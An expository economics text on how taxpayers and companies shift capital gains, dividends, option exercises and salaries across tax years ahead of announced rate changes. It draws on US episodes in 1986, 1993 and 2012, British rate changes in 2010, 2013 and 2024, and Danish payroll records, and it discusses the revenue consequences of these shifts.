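Three of the studies separately estimated the effects of permanent and temporary changes in tax rates, and defined a temporary change by comparing this year's rate with recent years' rates. On that definition, the reform would reduce gains in 1987 and have no effect in 1986. Lindsey pointed out that taxpayers had known about the increase well ahead, and ran alternative versions in which they compared this year's rate with the next two years' rates. There were 13 forecasts in all, including some that used both past and future rates and others that ignored temporary effects.

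One of the forward-looking versions came very close to predicting the size of the surge. It used Auten and Clotfelter's estimates and put 1986 gains at more than twice what Lindsey expected under the old law, or above $306 billion. Lindsey presented this version as an upper limit because it did not subtract the early sales from later years, but actual gains in 1986 were even higher.

The forecasts for 1987 did much worse. The table shows those that ignore temporary effects, and actual gains were about $144 billion.

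| Study | Elasticity with respect to the net-of-tax share | Forecast gains in 1987, $ billion | Gains under the old law that would make the forecast correct, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki | 10.50 | 37 | 684 |
| Treasury | 7.49 | 56 | 459 |
| Lindsey | 4.70 | 84 | 306 |
| Auten and Clotfelter | 3.67 | 98 | 262 |
| Minarik | 2.55 | 117 | 220 |

Lindsey assumed that people would have realized $177.5 billion in 1987 under the old law. This was probably too low, since his corresponding figure for 1986 was $152.9 billion, less than people had already realized in 1985. The last column therefore shows how high the old-law figure for 1987 would have to be for each elasticity to produce the gains people actually reported. The largest elasticity implies a figure four times the gains realized in 1985. Minarik's implies $220 billion, which is possible if gains would have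 kept growing at nearly the pace of the early 1980s. But this calculation treats the entire shortfall as permanent, although some of the missing gains had moved into 1986 and others had disappeared in the crash. All five elasticities were therefore probably too high as measures of the lasting response.

Twelve of the 13 revenue forecasts predicted that the higher rate would bring in less money over five years than the old one, and the other predicted almost no change. But gains in 1987 probably raised more than the $25.4 billion Lindsey expected under the old law. Raising less would have required an average tax rate on the actual gains below 18%, and Auerbach puts the average marginal rate that year at about 25%. The Treasury officially forecast an extra $12.5 billion in the first fiscal year, almost nothing extra in the next two, and modest increases after that.

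### What forecasters changed

The 1986 surge made economists more suspicious that timing had inflated the high elasticity estimates from individual tax returns. A correction to one influential study reinforced the suspicion. The study had followed individual taxpayers over several years to remove timing effects, but its corrected elasticity was 3.2, about as high as in studies that had not tried to remove them.

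In the Congressional Research Service's 2019 review of research since 1990, estimates of the permanent elasticity of realizations with respect to the tax rate run from 0.22 to 0.90, evaluated at a tax rate of 22%. The highest estimate from before 1990 was 3.8. Estimates based on lasting differences between US states range from 0.22 to 0.64. The two highest estimates, 0.79 and 0.90, both rely on tax rates in neighbouring years, so they may still partly reflect changes in when people sell. The coefficient behind the 0.90 estimate also varies more than fourfold between periods. That estimate implies that people would realize over four times as much gain as they do now if there were no taxes or trading costs, but their assets produce only about twice as much gain as they currently realize.

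Official elasticity assumptions have changed less than research estimates. The Treasury lowered its figure from 0.98 to 0.72. The Joint Committee on Taxation uses 0.68, which the Congressional Research Service thinks is essentially the committee's 1990 figure of 0.76 with a small technical adjustment. An elasticity of 0.68 is equivalent to about 2.4 when measured against the net-of-tax share, close to the lowest of the five elasticities that Lindsey tested. The review considers both official figures too high and concludes that the permanent elasticity is probably below 0.5.

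This leaves the lasting response uncertain by a factor of two or three. The evidence for a very large timing response is much stronger, because it does not depend on which statistical method is used. People nearly doubled the gains they realized in 1986, then cut them by more than half in 1987.

### British sales before the October 2024 Budget

The UK raised its capital gains tax rates on 30 October 2024, the same day the government announced the increase in its Budget, though the press and financial advisers had already been speculating about a rise. According to ICAEW's *CGT tips for 2024/25 tax returns*, the main rate went from 20% to 24% for people in the higher income tax bands and from 10% to 18% for everyone else.

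Taxpayers reported £127 billion of gains for the 2024-25 tax year, 82% more than the year before, and owed £24.2 billion in tax, up 89%. According to Panayi's *CGT liabilities surged 89% in 2024-25 tax year as Budget changes hit*, the reasons HMRC gave included the higher rates, a smaller tax-free allowance, another increase announced for April 2025, and speculation before the Budget.

The smaller allowance can explain very little of the extra gains. It fell from £6,000 to £3,000, and the number of people owing tax rose by 45% to 584,000, as International Adviser reported in *Tax experts warn record CGT receipts could ‘leave hole in fiscal plan’*. Anyone who owed tax only because of this change had gains of less than £6,000, so even if that was true of all of the roughly 181,000 additional people, together they could have added at most £1.1 billion to total gains, which rose by about £57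 billion.

Large sales by a few people matter much more. Pollitt (2026) reported in *Wealthy investors drive record £24.2bn Capital Gains Tax bill* that fewer than 1% of those who paid capital gains tax owed 45% of it.

Measured against the previous year, the excess is 9.8 months of normal gains. But the previous year was weak. HMRC's *Capital Gains Tax commentary* (2024) gives gains of £80.6 billion for the year before that, and measured against that year the excess is 6.9 months. Both figures are upper limits on the rumours' effect, because they cover a whole tax year and some sellers were responding to a different deadline. Owners selling a business can qualify for a reduced rate, and the Budget gave them more than five months' notice that this rate would rise from 10% to 14% in April 2025 and to 18% a year later (HMRC, *CG10245*).

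Sellers who owe tax on a home other than their main one must report and pay it within 60 days, so monthly figures exist for these sales. RSM UK's *The hidden trends in the CGT statistics* puts the tax on them at £408 million for October 2024, more than double the figure for most other months of that year. The Budget then left the rates on residential property unchanged. People who had hurried to sell a second home saved no tax, and many had probably given up a property they would otherwise have kept for longer.

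It is too early to measure the reversal because most of the tax on a year's gains is due the following January. *'Good news' for Treasury as CGT receipts hit £21.5bn* (Panayi, 2026) reports receipts of £21.5 billion for the first 11 months of 2025–26, up from £13.3 billion a year earlier. That money came mainly from sales in the year of the rush. Tax on the first full year at the new rates is mostly due in January 2027.

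Investors had another false alarm before the Budget of 28 October 2026. The press named capital gains tax as one of the taxes most likely to rise, and one tax lawyer predicted that some people would again sell early while others would delay selling for years. Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026) reported that the government left the main rates unchanged.

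## Dividends and top incomes before the 2013 US tax rise

The top US tax rate on dividends was due to rise in January 2011 but did not rise until 2013. Congress had cut it from 38.6% to 15% in 2003, but only until the end of 2010. Dividends would then be taxed as ordinary income again, at a top rate of 39.6%. Krupa and Utke (2019) recount in *Whose Taxes Matter?* that companies found it hard to predict what a deadlocked Congress would do in a weak economy. A two-year extension of the lower rate became law on 17 December 2010, two weeks before the deadline.

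The second deadline was 31 December 2012. A 3.8% surtax on high earners' investment income, which Congress had passed in March 2010, would start the next day. President Obama's re-election on 6 November, eight weeks before the deadline, made some increase almost certain. But nobody knew how far the tax on dividends would rise until Obama signed a compromise on 2 January 2013. The rates below come from the Chicago Fed's *The Fiscal Cliff and the Dynamics of Income* (2014) and apply to married couples with incomes above $450,000.

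| Income | 2012 | 2013 if Congress did nothing | 2013 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 15% | 43.4% | 23.8% |
| Long-term capital gains | 15% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Ordinary income | 35% | 39.6% | 39.6% |

A shareholder paying the top rate kept $850 of every $1,000 in dividends in December 2012 and had reason to fear keeping only $566 in January. The actual figure was $762. The amount kept therefore fell by about a tenth instead of the feared third, a loss similar to that of investors who missed the deadline at the end of 1986.

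### Early and special dividends

A company can pay its shareholders early by changing the date of a regular dividend. Wal-Mart moved one from 2 January 2013 to 27 December 2012, according to IR Impact's *US special payments surge as fiscal cliff looms* (2012). At an annual interest rate of 5%, paying six days early costs a company 82 cents per $1,000 of dividends and saves a shareholder paying the top rate $88 in tax.

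A company can also pay a special dividend, a one-off payment on top of its regular dividends. This takes more cash, because the company may not have planned to pay the money out for years, if at all.

Hanlon and Hoopes (2014), in *What do firms do when dividend tax rates change?*, found that special dividends surged in the last months of 2010 and again in 2012, and that some companies moved their January dividends into December. Their sample starts in 1980 and leaves out investment funds, property trusts and companies incorporated abroad. They estimated how much more likely a special dividend was in November and December of 2010 and 2012 than at other times. Krupa and Utke repeated the analysis on payments from 1991 to 2017, controlling for the season, the year and each company's cash, size and profitability, and again found both surges.

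Hanlon and Hoopes measured the shift in regular dividends by taking companies that had paid one in January and checking whether they made the next January's payment in December instead. Krupa and Utke found that 8.2% of these companies moved the payment in 2010 and 46.3% did in 2012, when a tax rise looked much more certain.

The Chicago Fed counted 179 regular dividends, worth more than $6 billion, that firms moved from early 2013 into late 2012. There had been 14 such cases in 2010 and two in 2011. Early payments and special dividends together totaled $34.0 billion in the last quarter of 2012, compared with $5.6 billion a year earlier and $14.3 billion in 2010.

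The US national accounts give a somewhat lower total. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income Rises in December* (2013) estimates that early and special payments added $25.8 billion to dividend income in November 2012 and $291.0 billion in December. These are annual rates, twelve times the monthly amounts, so the actual sums were about $2.2 billion and $24.3 billion. TaxProf Blog (2013) reports that personal dividend income rose by 34.3% in December, which implies that dividends in a normal month were a little over $60 billion. Firms therefore moved only about 0.4 months of normal dividends, whereas investors moved at least five months of normal capital gains in 1986.

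The total was small because most companies did not pay a special dividend ahead of the tax rise. Of 1,329 companies that paid dividends around this time, about 190 paid a special one (John, Krupa and Utke, 2022, *The Cost of Misaligned Incentives*).

The tax saving was smaller still. John and colleagues cite Hanlon and Hoopes's estimate that companies paid out over $7 billion in special dividends, which would have saved taxable shareholders more than $1 billion if the top rate had risen to 43.4%. Hanlon and Hoopes's total is far below the others partly because their sample is narrower. The rate rose by 8.8 percentage points rather than 28.4, so the saving on the same payments was less than a third of what it would have been at 43.4%. Shareholders who received early dividends in 2010 saved nothing the following year, because the rate stayed at 15%.

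### Had these companies always paid?

*The Impact of Special Dividend Announcements, Insider Ownership, and Tax Increases* (Mellet, 2013) gives monthly counts of special dividends that listed US companies announced.

| Month | Average, 2004–11 | Highest, 2004–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 36.9 | 53 (in 2010) | 54 |
| November | 73.8 | 97 (in 2010) | 228 |
| December | 180.9 | 233 (in 2007) | 483 |

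Companies usually announce more special dividends late in the year, so the right comparison is with the same months of earlier years. On that basis, companies made about 470 extra announcements in the last quarter of 2012. The first three quarters had been normal.

Some observers doubted at the time that taxes had much to do with the special dividends. Fortune's *Don't believe the hype about special dividends* cited a count by the research firm Birinyi Associates, which found that only 15 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies had announced a special dividend since 1 October. Of those, 11 had also paid one in the previous three years. The year's total so far, $13 billion, was only the fourth largest since 1992. Steve Wynn, head of the casino company Wynn Resorts, had blamed "confiscatory tax policies" for its special dividend, but the company had paid special dividends in six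 of the past seven years.

The Wynn case is a fair reason not to take companies' explanations at face value, but the argument is weak as an objection to the surge as a whole. The averages for 2004 to 2011 already include companies that regularly pay special dividends, and those companies alone could not have tripled the November total. The three-year look-back also includes late 2010, when shareholders expected the same tax rise, so a company that paid in both 2010 and 2012 may have been responding to taxes both times. Fortune's article appeared before most of the December announcements, and the companies that paid were smaller than average, so a count of the largest 500 would miss many of them.

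Dollar totals are a poor test because one company can dominate them. Microsoft's $32 billion payout in December 2004 raised personal dividend income more than all the early payments of December 2012 did, according to TaxProf Blog. The best evidence against the sceptics is that about 179 companies moved a regular dividend from January to December, compared with only two the year before. A habit of paying special dividends cannot explain that increase.

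The number of announcements is less certain than the increase. Mellet's monthly figures come from Standard & Poor's, but a search of another database for payments by companies on the two main US exchanges found only about 330 for the whole quarter.

Special dividends did not obviously drop the year after the 2012 surge. The Chicago Fed counted 276 special payments in November and December 2013, compared with 711 in the same months of 2012 and 214 in 2011. If companies had simply paid their 2013 special dividends a year early, the 2013 count should have been unusually low. Companies probably diverted much of the money from other uses, or from payments planned for later years.

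### Who decided and who gained

Investors can choose when to sell their shares, but only a company's board can bring a dividend forward, and boards often include large shareholders. Las Vegas Sands, a casino operator, paid out about $2.26 billion in December 2012. Its chairman, Sheldon Adelson, and his wife controlled 52% of the company, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas Sands declares $2.75 per share special dividend*. If the top rate applied to their whole share, paying in December saved them about $103 million compared with the 2013 rate as enacted, and about $334 million compared with the higher rate they had reason to fear.

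Hanlon and Hoopes found that companies were more likely to pay special dividends, and to pay regular ones early, if insiders such as executives and directors owned a relatively large share of the company. The Chicago Fed noticed the same pattern among the largest payers, which included Nike and Oracle. Apple, which had more than $140 billion in cash but little insider ownership, was not among them.

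Other shareholders' taxes mattered too. Krupa and Utke used a classification of institutional investors as tax-sensitive or tax-insensitive, inferred from their trading. Many of the tax-insensitive institutions, such as pension funds, owe no tax on dividends. Tax-insensitive institutions held 44.7% of the average company in the sample, while tax-sensitive ones held 6.9%.

For a company with no institutional shareholders, the chance that a given payment was a special dividend rose by 11.7 percentage points in late 2012. Each additional percentage point of ownership by tax-insensitive institutions reduced this increase by about 0.1 points. The increase was about 7 points at the average level of such ownership, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for a company that these institutions owned entirely. The pattern in 2010 was almost the same.

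Insiders seem to have secured special dividends even at companies where few other owners stood to gain. In the third of the sample where tax-insensitive institutions owned the most, they held 78% of the shares on average, yet special dividends were still more likely where insiders owned more. But insider ownership made no significant difference to special dividends at companies where large, long-term institutional investors held relatively big stakes.

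Krupa and Utke conclude that these long-term investors stopped insiders from putting their own tax bills first. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because such investors held only 5% of the average company and had no stake in many. Companies in which they held more were also more likely to move a January dividend into December, which cost little and helped taxable shareholders, so these investors did not oppose early payment in general.

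Mellet looked at 320 special dividend announcements and found that the companies' shares beat the S&P 500 by an average of 2.2% over the five days around the news. *Pricing Firms' Responsiveness to Shareholder Tax Incentives* (2013) reports that share prices reacted more strongly to early and special dividends than the tax saving alone could explain. Investors may have seen the payments as a sign that managers were attentive to shareholders' interests.

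### How companies found the money

John and colleagues examined whether companies gave anything up to pay these dividends. They compared the quarterly accounts of 88 companies that paid a special dividend in late 2012 with those of other companies that had recently paid dividends or bought back shares. Buybacks also return cash to shareholders, so a company that cuts buybacks to pay a dividend mainly changes the form of the payment.

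The companies cut buybacks in the quarter of the dividend and just afterwards, but they also cut capital spending and research and development relative to the comparison group. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the dividend. Their investment then fell for several quarters and returned to its earlier path over the following years. A lack of good projects does not seem to explain the cuts, because the companies that paid had higher market values relative to their assets than the others, which usually means investors expect them to grow.

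John and colleagues found little sign that companies borrowed to pay special dividends, but the Associated Press' *Just how special are special dividends?* (2012) warned that some were borrowing a lot of money to do so. Both can be true if a few companies borrowed heavily and most did not. Non-financial US companies with good credit ratings also sold more than $100 billion of bonds in November 2012, a monthly record, but interest rates were very low, so many companies were selling bonds for other reasons.

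Which spending companies cut depended on who owned them. Where insiders owned a lot and tax-insensitive institutions held much of the rest, companies cut research but not capital spending, and their productivity fell. Investors reacted less favourably to these companies' dividends, and often negatively. Where tax-insensitive institutions dominated and insiders owned little, companies cut capital spending but not research, and their productivity did not fall. John and colleagues interpret the research cuts as managers sacrificing the company's future for their own tax savings, and the capital spending cuts as outside investors restraining managers who liked to expand.

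The evidence for this account of motives is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall in investment, because there were only 88 companies to divide between the ownership groups. The overall fall is still notable because changing the date of a dividend looks like a purely financial decision. Companies had little time to arrange cheaper funding, and some apparently paid for the dividends by cutting whatever spending they could stop quickly. Investment returned to its old path, but that does not mean companies made up what they had cut.

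### The top 1%

The same deadline affected how much income wealthy people reported. Saez measured this as their share of all income, including capital gains, on US tax returns.

| Share of total income | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of families | 19.6% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Top 0.1% | 9.3% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| Next 0.9% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 11.1% |

The rise of 3.2 percentage points in 2012 was the largest in a single year since 1986. Three quarters of it went to the top 0.1%, families with incomes above roughly $2 million. Families just below the top 1%, whose tax rates hardly changed, had no spike. Economic growth and share prices were similar in 2012 and 2013, so they cannot explain a jump followed by a fall.

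Saez estimates that the top 1% moved about 11% of their 2013 income, or 1.3 months' worth, into 2012. A simple calculation from the table gives a similar result. The top 1%'s share of income had been growing by 0.75 percentage points a year since 2009. At that pace, it would have been about 20.4% in 2012 and 21.1% in 2013. The excess over this trend in 2012 equals 1.4 months of normal income, and the shortfall in 2013 is about 45% of that excess. The shortfalls from 2013 to 2015 add up to nearly 90% of the excess, although some of that may be a lasting response to the higher tax rates.

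The types of income responded very differently. The table gives elasticities with respect to the net-of-tax share, from comparing 2012 with 2013.

| Type of income | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Next 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Dividends | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Business income | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Wages, salaries and pensions | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All income | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

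Capital gains account for most of the spike. Some of the selling came on the final trading day of 2012, when investors traded nearly $225 billion of shares, about double the figure for the same day in each of the three previous years. The Chicago Fed found no unusual volume in the rest of the quarter, but total volume is a crude measure of tax-driven selling, as it was in 1986.

Dividends responded about as strongly as capital gains, although they had not moved at all before the 1993 tax rise, when the incentive was almost as large. Saez suggests that companies may have learned to use special dividends after the 2003 tax cut. The growth of private equity firms, which own whole companies and can decide when those companies pay out cash, may also have contributed. Wages moved much less, except at the very top, where executives can choose when to exercise stock options.

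Capital gains responded far less than in 1986. The equivalent elasticity for the top 1% between 1986 and 1987 was 10.5. By these figures, the top 1%'s gains fell by about two thirds relative to national income after the 1986 deadline, but only by about a third after the 2012 one, although the loss from waiting was similar. Saez suggests that the longer notice in 1986 may be a reason. The stock market probably widened the difference, since it crashed in October 1987 but rose strongly throughout 2013.

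### What the shift cost the government

The short-run elasticities count shifted income twice, and the lasting response looks much smaller. Saez's preferred estimate of the lasting response, 0.26, assumes that without the tax rise the top 1%'s share would have kept growing at its 2009 to 2011 pace. Top income shares followed roughly this path after the recessions of the early 1990s and 2001. But they slipped slightly between 2010 and 2011, so the assumed growth depends heavily on the rise from 2009 to 2010. Assuming instead that the share would have grown at its average rate since 1978 gives an elasticity of −0.44.

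The short-run response was more than four times as large as this preferred estimate of the lasting one, yet Saez calculates that each cost the government about the same fraction of the extra revenue it expected. For income that people move, the fraction lost is

e × a × Δτ / (1 − τ)

where e is the short-run elasticity, τ is the old marginal rate, Δτ is the increase, and a describes how top incomes are distributed. With e = 1.2, a = 1.5, τ = 0.32 and Δτ = 0.073, the loss is 19%. For income that disappears, τ replaces Δτ in the numerator. With an elasticity of 0.26 the loss is again close to 19%.

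Income moved into 2012 was taxed at the 2012 rate, about three quarters of the new one, so the government lost only the difference, and only once. When someone stops earning or reporting an amount altogether, the government loses all the tax on it every year.

### Limits of the published tables

Saez used tables from the US tax authority that group taxpayers by income. The tables come out quickly and anyone can use them to check his results, but they do not follow individuals from year to year. Some families in the top 1% in 2012 were not in it in 2013, and selling a large asset could move a family into the group for a single year. Saez therefore could not confirm directly from the tables that people with unusually high incomes in 2012 had unusually low ones in 2013.

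Ranking people by total income could also exaggerate the response of dividends and gains, since anyone who receives a large payment moves up the ranking. Saez checked for this problem in wages by using Social Security records that rank people by wages alone. This changed the elasticity for the top 1% only from 0.44 to 0.43. No such check was available for dividends or gains. The 2015 figures were also preliminary, based on tax returns processed by late May 2016.

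Studies using individual tax records have supported the main results. Saez reports that Auten, Splinter and Nelson applied the same method with more precise tax rates and also found large short-run elasticities. Kawano, Weber and Whitten followed individuals over time and found very small medium-run elasticities. Auten, Splinter and Nelson also found a response unrelated to timing. The 3.8% surtax applied to S corporation profits only if the owner was a passive investor, and after 2013 owners reported more of these profits as active income, which was exempt from the surtax.

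## Salaries, bonuses and stock options moved across a tax year

Most employees have no say over which tax year their pay falls in, because payroll runs on a fixed calendar, but executives with stock options do have a say. An option gives them the right to buy one of the company's shares at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. *The Taxation of Executive Compensation* (Hall and Liebman, 2000) explains that executives typically wait three to five years before they can use all the options in a grant. They can then exercise most options on any day until ten years after the grant. The profit becomes taxable as ordinary income on the day of exercise. The company can deduct the same amount from its own taxable income, so it has little reason to object to an early exercise, which also brings its deduction forward.

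### Executives and the 1993 tax rise

The top US federal income tax rate rose from 31% in 1992 to 39.6% in 1993. An executive with $1 million of profit in exercisable stock options would have kept $690,000 by exercising them in December 1992 and $604,000 by exercising them in January. The press reported that Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, was among those who exercised their options in 1992.

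In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, Goolsbee measured how common this was, using the pay of several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. The method relates each executive's income to two tax rates, this year's and next year's. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(z_t) = a × ln(1 − τ_t) + b × ln(1 − τ_{t+1}) + other factors

where z_t is income in year t and τ_t is the marginal tax rate that year. If executives report more income when they keep more of it, a is positive. If they also hurry to take income before a tax rise, b is negative. When a new rate has come to stay, both tax terms change by the same amount, so the lasting elasticity is a + b. Comparing 1992 with 1993 gives only a, which counts shifted income twice.

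Goolsbee found that the elasticity of taxable income was above one in the short run, but at most 0.4 and probably close to zero after a year. Nearly all of the response came from executives who exercised many options in 1992 and few in 1993. Executives without options were one-sixth as responsive, and salaries and bonuses hardly changed.

The executives in the sample could account for as much as 20% of the change in wage and salary income among the million richest US taxpayers, and a single executive could account for more than 2%.

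Eissa and Giertz (2006), in *Trends in High Incomes and Behavioral Responses to Taxation*, applied a similar method to data on 10,179 executives from 1992 to 2004. For the 1993 rise, they estimated b at −0.63 and the lasting elasticity at 0.19, which implies that a was 0.82. The rise cut the net-of-tax share by about an eighth, so their estimate of b implies that executives earned about 9% more in 1992 than they otherwise would have, or one extra month's pay. Goolsbee's estimates of b, −0.76 and −0.87, imply 1.3 to 1.5 months.

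### How much of the 1992 surge was the stock market?

Goolsbee estimated how many options executives would have exercised without the tax rise by assuming that their incomes would have followed a straight-line trend. Hall and Liebman objected that share prices had jumped. A higher share price makes options more valuable, and an executive whose wealth is tied up in one company may want to cash some in after a good year. Hall and Liebman assembled 15 years of data on chief executives, which also covered the tax reforms of 1981 and 1986.

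The table shows averages per chief executive, in 1994 dollars. The 1980s and 1990s samples do not cover exactly the same companies.

| Year | Top tax rate | Option profits taken, $ million | Value of options held at start of year, $ million | Profits as a share of value held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 50% | 0.35 | 1.78 | 19% |
| 1987 | 38.5% | 0.59 | 2.23 | 27% |
| 1988 | 28% | 0.39 | 2.38 | 16% |
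| 1990 | 28% | 0.62 | 2.88 | 21% |
| 1991 | 31% | 0.55 | 2.69 | 20% |
| 1992 | 31% | 1.25 | 4.55 | 27% |
| 1993 | 39.6% | 0.74 | 4.30 | 17% |
| 1994 | 42.5% | 0.38 | 5.11 | 7% |

Option profits more than doubled in 1992, but the options were also worth 69% more at the start of that year than a year earlier. If chief executives had cashed in the same share of their holdings as in 1990 and 1991, they would have made about $0.95 million each in 1992. Higher share prices therefore explain a little over half of the increase. The remaining $0.30 million is about a month and a half of total pay. That matches the upper end of what Goolsbee's estimates imply, so the two studies differ less in their numbers than in their conclusions.

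Even the $0.30 million may not all be due to tax. Chief executives cashed in nearly as large a share of their options in 1987, although they had a good reason to wait: the top rate was due to fall by another 10.5 percentage points in January. That year also followed a strong stock market. When Hall and Liebman ran Goolsbee's kind of equation on the 1986 reform, b was positive, meaning executives took income early just before a tax cut. For the 1981 reform, b was close to zero.

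For 1993, they first reproduced Goolsbee's result, with b at about −1. When they added share price growth and the value of each executive's options to the equation, b shrank to −0.13. But this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5, which includes both zero and one of Goolsbee's two estimates.

The 1980s are also a weaker test than they look. Both reforms cut tax rates, so an executive who wanted to save tax had to delay income, and could not delay exercising options that were about to expire. Options were a much smaller part of pay in the early 1980s. Eissa and Giertz add that some of Hall and Liebman's main estimates are statistically significant but have the wrong sign, which suggests that the equation is missing something important.

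Their own equation has a similar problem. Around the 2001 tax cut, they again found that executives moved a lot of income between years, but the estimated lasting elasticity was negative. Share prices rose sharply and then collapsed in that period, and options rose and fell with them. They say their results are not definitive and suspect that other influences on top pay matter a great deal.

Share prices explain the fall in option profits after 1992 least well. Chief executives held options worth $5.1 million on average at the start of 1994, the most in any year of the sample, but took profits of only $0.38 million. At the 1990–91 rate they would have taken almost $1.1 million. The shortfall is more than twice the 1992 excess, so profits taken early cannot account for all of it. Some executives may have kept their options because the tax rate was now higher, or because they expected share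 prices to keep rising.

The remaining evidence points to a shift of perhaps one month's pay, and at most about a month and a half's, among executives with options. The finding that executives barely shifted their salaries ahead of the tax rise looks safer. In Hall and Liebman's data, average salary and bonus rose from $1.02 million in 1991 to $1.07 million in 1992 and $1.21 million in 1993, with no sign of a bulge before the rise. Other high earners may have behaved differently. A study by Sammartino and Weiner, cited by Kreiner and colleagues, found signs in aggregate data that people had moved bonuses ahead of the same deadline. Kreiner and colleagues suggest that top executives used their options because it was easier and worth more, while high earners without options moved bonuses and salary.

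### Why the postwar record looks so flat

Frydman and Molloy studied executive pay from 1946 to 2005 and ruled out an elasticity of total taxable pay above 0.2. Their estimate compares pay from one year to the next, so if executives had regularly moved pay ahead of tax changes, it should have reflected some of that.

But for much of that period, executives had little pay they could move between tax years. The estimates draw mainly on tax changes before 1973, when executives at different pay levels still faced different rates. Most stock options in the 1950s and 1960s were not taxed on exercise, and executives paid capital gains tax when they sold the shares. Their taxable pay was therefore mostly salary and bonus, which hardly moved in 1992 either.

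Their study is also mainly about how much executives earned and in what form. They accept that some reforms changed when executives took bonuses and exercised options, and they cite evidence that executives backdated exercises, recording an earlier date than the real one, partly to save tax.

### Britain's 50% rate

Britain's 50% rate on income above £150,000 began in April 2010, after about a year's notice, and applied to roughly 300,000 people. Their declared income fell from £116 billion in the last year of the old rate to £87 billion in the first year of the new one, according to BBC News.

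The £29 billion drop counts shifted income twice, because that income raised the first year's total and lowered the second's. It also leaves out the growth that would have happened without the tax rise. HMRC estimated that the group's income would then have been about £98 billion in the first year and £107 billion in the second, as the economy and share prices recovered. Actual income was therefore £18 billion above the estimate in the first year and £20 billion below it in the second. HMRC attributed £12.3 billion of the £20 billion to income that people had already taken and £7.7 billion to a lasting response.

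The British group therefore brought forward about two months of income, compared with the 1.3 months that the top 1% of Americans moved before the 2013 tax rise. But the British had more to gain from moving income, because their tax rise cut the share of extra income they kept after tax by a sixth, while the American rise cut it by about a tenth.

The amount might have been higher if the government had not also imposed a one-off tax on bank payrolls in 2009–10, which gave banks less reason to pay bonuses early. On the other hand, the income tax reform created an effective rate of 60% on a band of income just above £100,000. This gave some people a reason to bring forward enough income to drop below £100,000 in the following year, rather than just below £150,000.

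HMRC found that people brought income forward mainly by paying themselves dividends early from companies they owned and ran. These owners decide when to pay dividends and can pay out profits built up over several years, while an employee can usually bring forward only the next bonus or a few months' salary. HMRC therefore assumed that 85% of the employment income people brought forward came from the following year, compared with only 45% of the dividends, and that the rest came from later years.

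The shift took a long time to unwind. Browne and Phillips found that top incomes grew by only about 7% in the second year of the 50% rate, no faster than the incomes of people just below the threshold. Top incomes should have rebounded strongly that year if most of the shifted income had come from the first year, as HMRC thought. Browne and Phillips estimate that 45% came from the first year, about a sixth from the second, and the rest, over a third, from later years.

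This makes the lasting response hard to measure even after two years. Browne and Phillips' preferred elasticity is 0.58 for the first year and 0.95 for the second. The second figure falls to 0.80 if people were also delaying income until the rate came down again, and to 0.40 if, in addition, all the income people had brought forward came from the first two years. Nobody could observe which assumption was right, and the estimate of whether the tax raised or lost money depends on which one is used.

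### What the shift did to tax receipts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated that the shift raised the tax due for 2009–10 by £6.1 billion, then lowered it by £5.0 billion, £1.4 billion and £0.6 billion over the next three years. This left the government with a one-off net cost of about £1 billion. The government's costing of the 50% rate, published in March 2010, had allowed for people earning or reporting less, but not for shifting.

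The timing of tax payments would have made the 50% rate look successful at first to anyone judging it by receipts. People who file their own tax returns settle much of their bill nine months after the tax year ends, so tax on the dividends they took early reached the government during the first year of the new rate. Receipts from these taxpayers were higher than the OBR expected that year and lower than it expected the next.

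### Waiting for the 45% rate

The cut to 45% in April 2013 also came with about a year's notice. Ronnie Ludwig, an accountant, told BBC News that the delay was surprising and predicted that people would keep their income down for another year.

Delaying £100 of income saved people £5, half the £10 they had saved by bringing it forward in 2010. The OBR assumed that people would delay about £6.25 billion of income, a little over a third of what they had brought forward earlier. This would reduce the tax due in the last year of the 50% rate by £3.4 billion and add £3.3 billion to the following year's, so the government would lose only £100 million to £200 million.

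The OBR first expected delayed pay to reduce the tax that employers deduct from pay in 2012–13 by £2.4 billion, but later lowered its estimate to £1.7 billion. At a 50% tax rate, £1.7 billion corresponds to about £3.4 billion of delayed pay. The estimate excludes dividends and other income that people report on their own tax returns, so it can't be used to compare the total shift with the one before 2010.

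The delay soon produced a misleading statistic. In 2016 the chancellor, George Osborne, said that revenue from people paying the top rate had risen by £8 billion in the year of the cut, which he said "completely defies" the opposition's predictions. Full Fact's *Did cutting the 50p rate of tax raise £8 billion?* confirmed the increase but explained that delayed income had lowered receipts in the year before the cut and inflated them in the year it took effect. The £8 billion increase therefore did not measure how much revenue the cut had raised.

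### Danish payslips

Unlike the British data, which show what a group of taxpayers did over a year, Denmark's monthly payroll records show which individuals moved their pay. The Danish parliament approved the 2010 cut in the top marginal rate, from 63% to 56%, at the end of May 2009, so high earners had seven months to arrange to delay some of their pay until 2010.

Danish law made it fairly easy to move salary into the next tax year. Employees owe tax when their employer pays them, and employers may pay wages up to six months after the work. An employer could therefore legally pay a December salary in January, as a tax official said in a newspaper in October 2009. Employees needed their employer's cooperation, because employers report wages to the tax authority. Kreiner and colleagues note that the same arrangement would be illegal in the United States.

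Someone in the top bracket who delayed a month's pay saved 7% of it in tax, which increased their take-home pay for that month by 18%. The average top manager, who earned 72,000 kroner a month, could save about 5,000 kroner (roughly $900) by waiting a few weeks.

Kreiner and colleagues compared 219,179 private-sector employees who would gain from a delay in pay with about 110,000 who earned slightly less and had almost nothing to gain. Relative to the second group, the first group's pay was 3% below normal in November 2009, 5% below normal in December and 9% above normal in January, so employers had moved less than a tenth of a month's pay on average. The share moved rose steadily with income, from about 5% in the lowest-paid part of the group to nearly 30% among the top 1% of earners.

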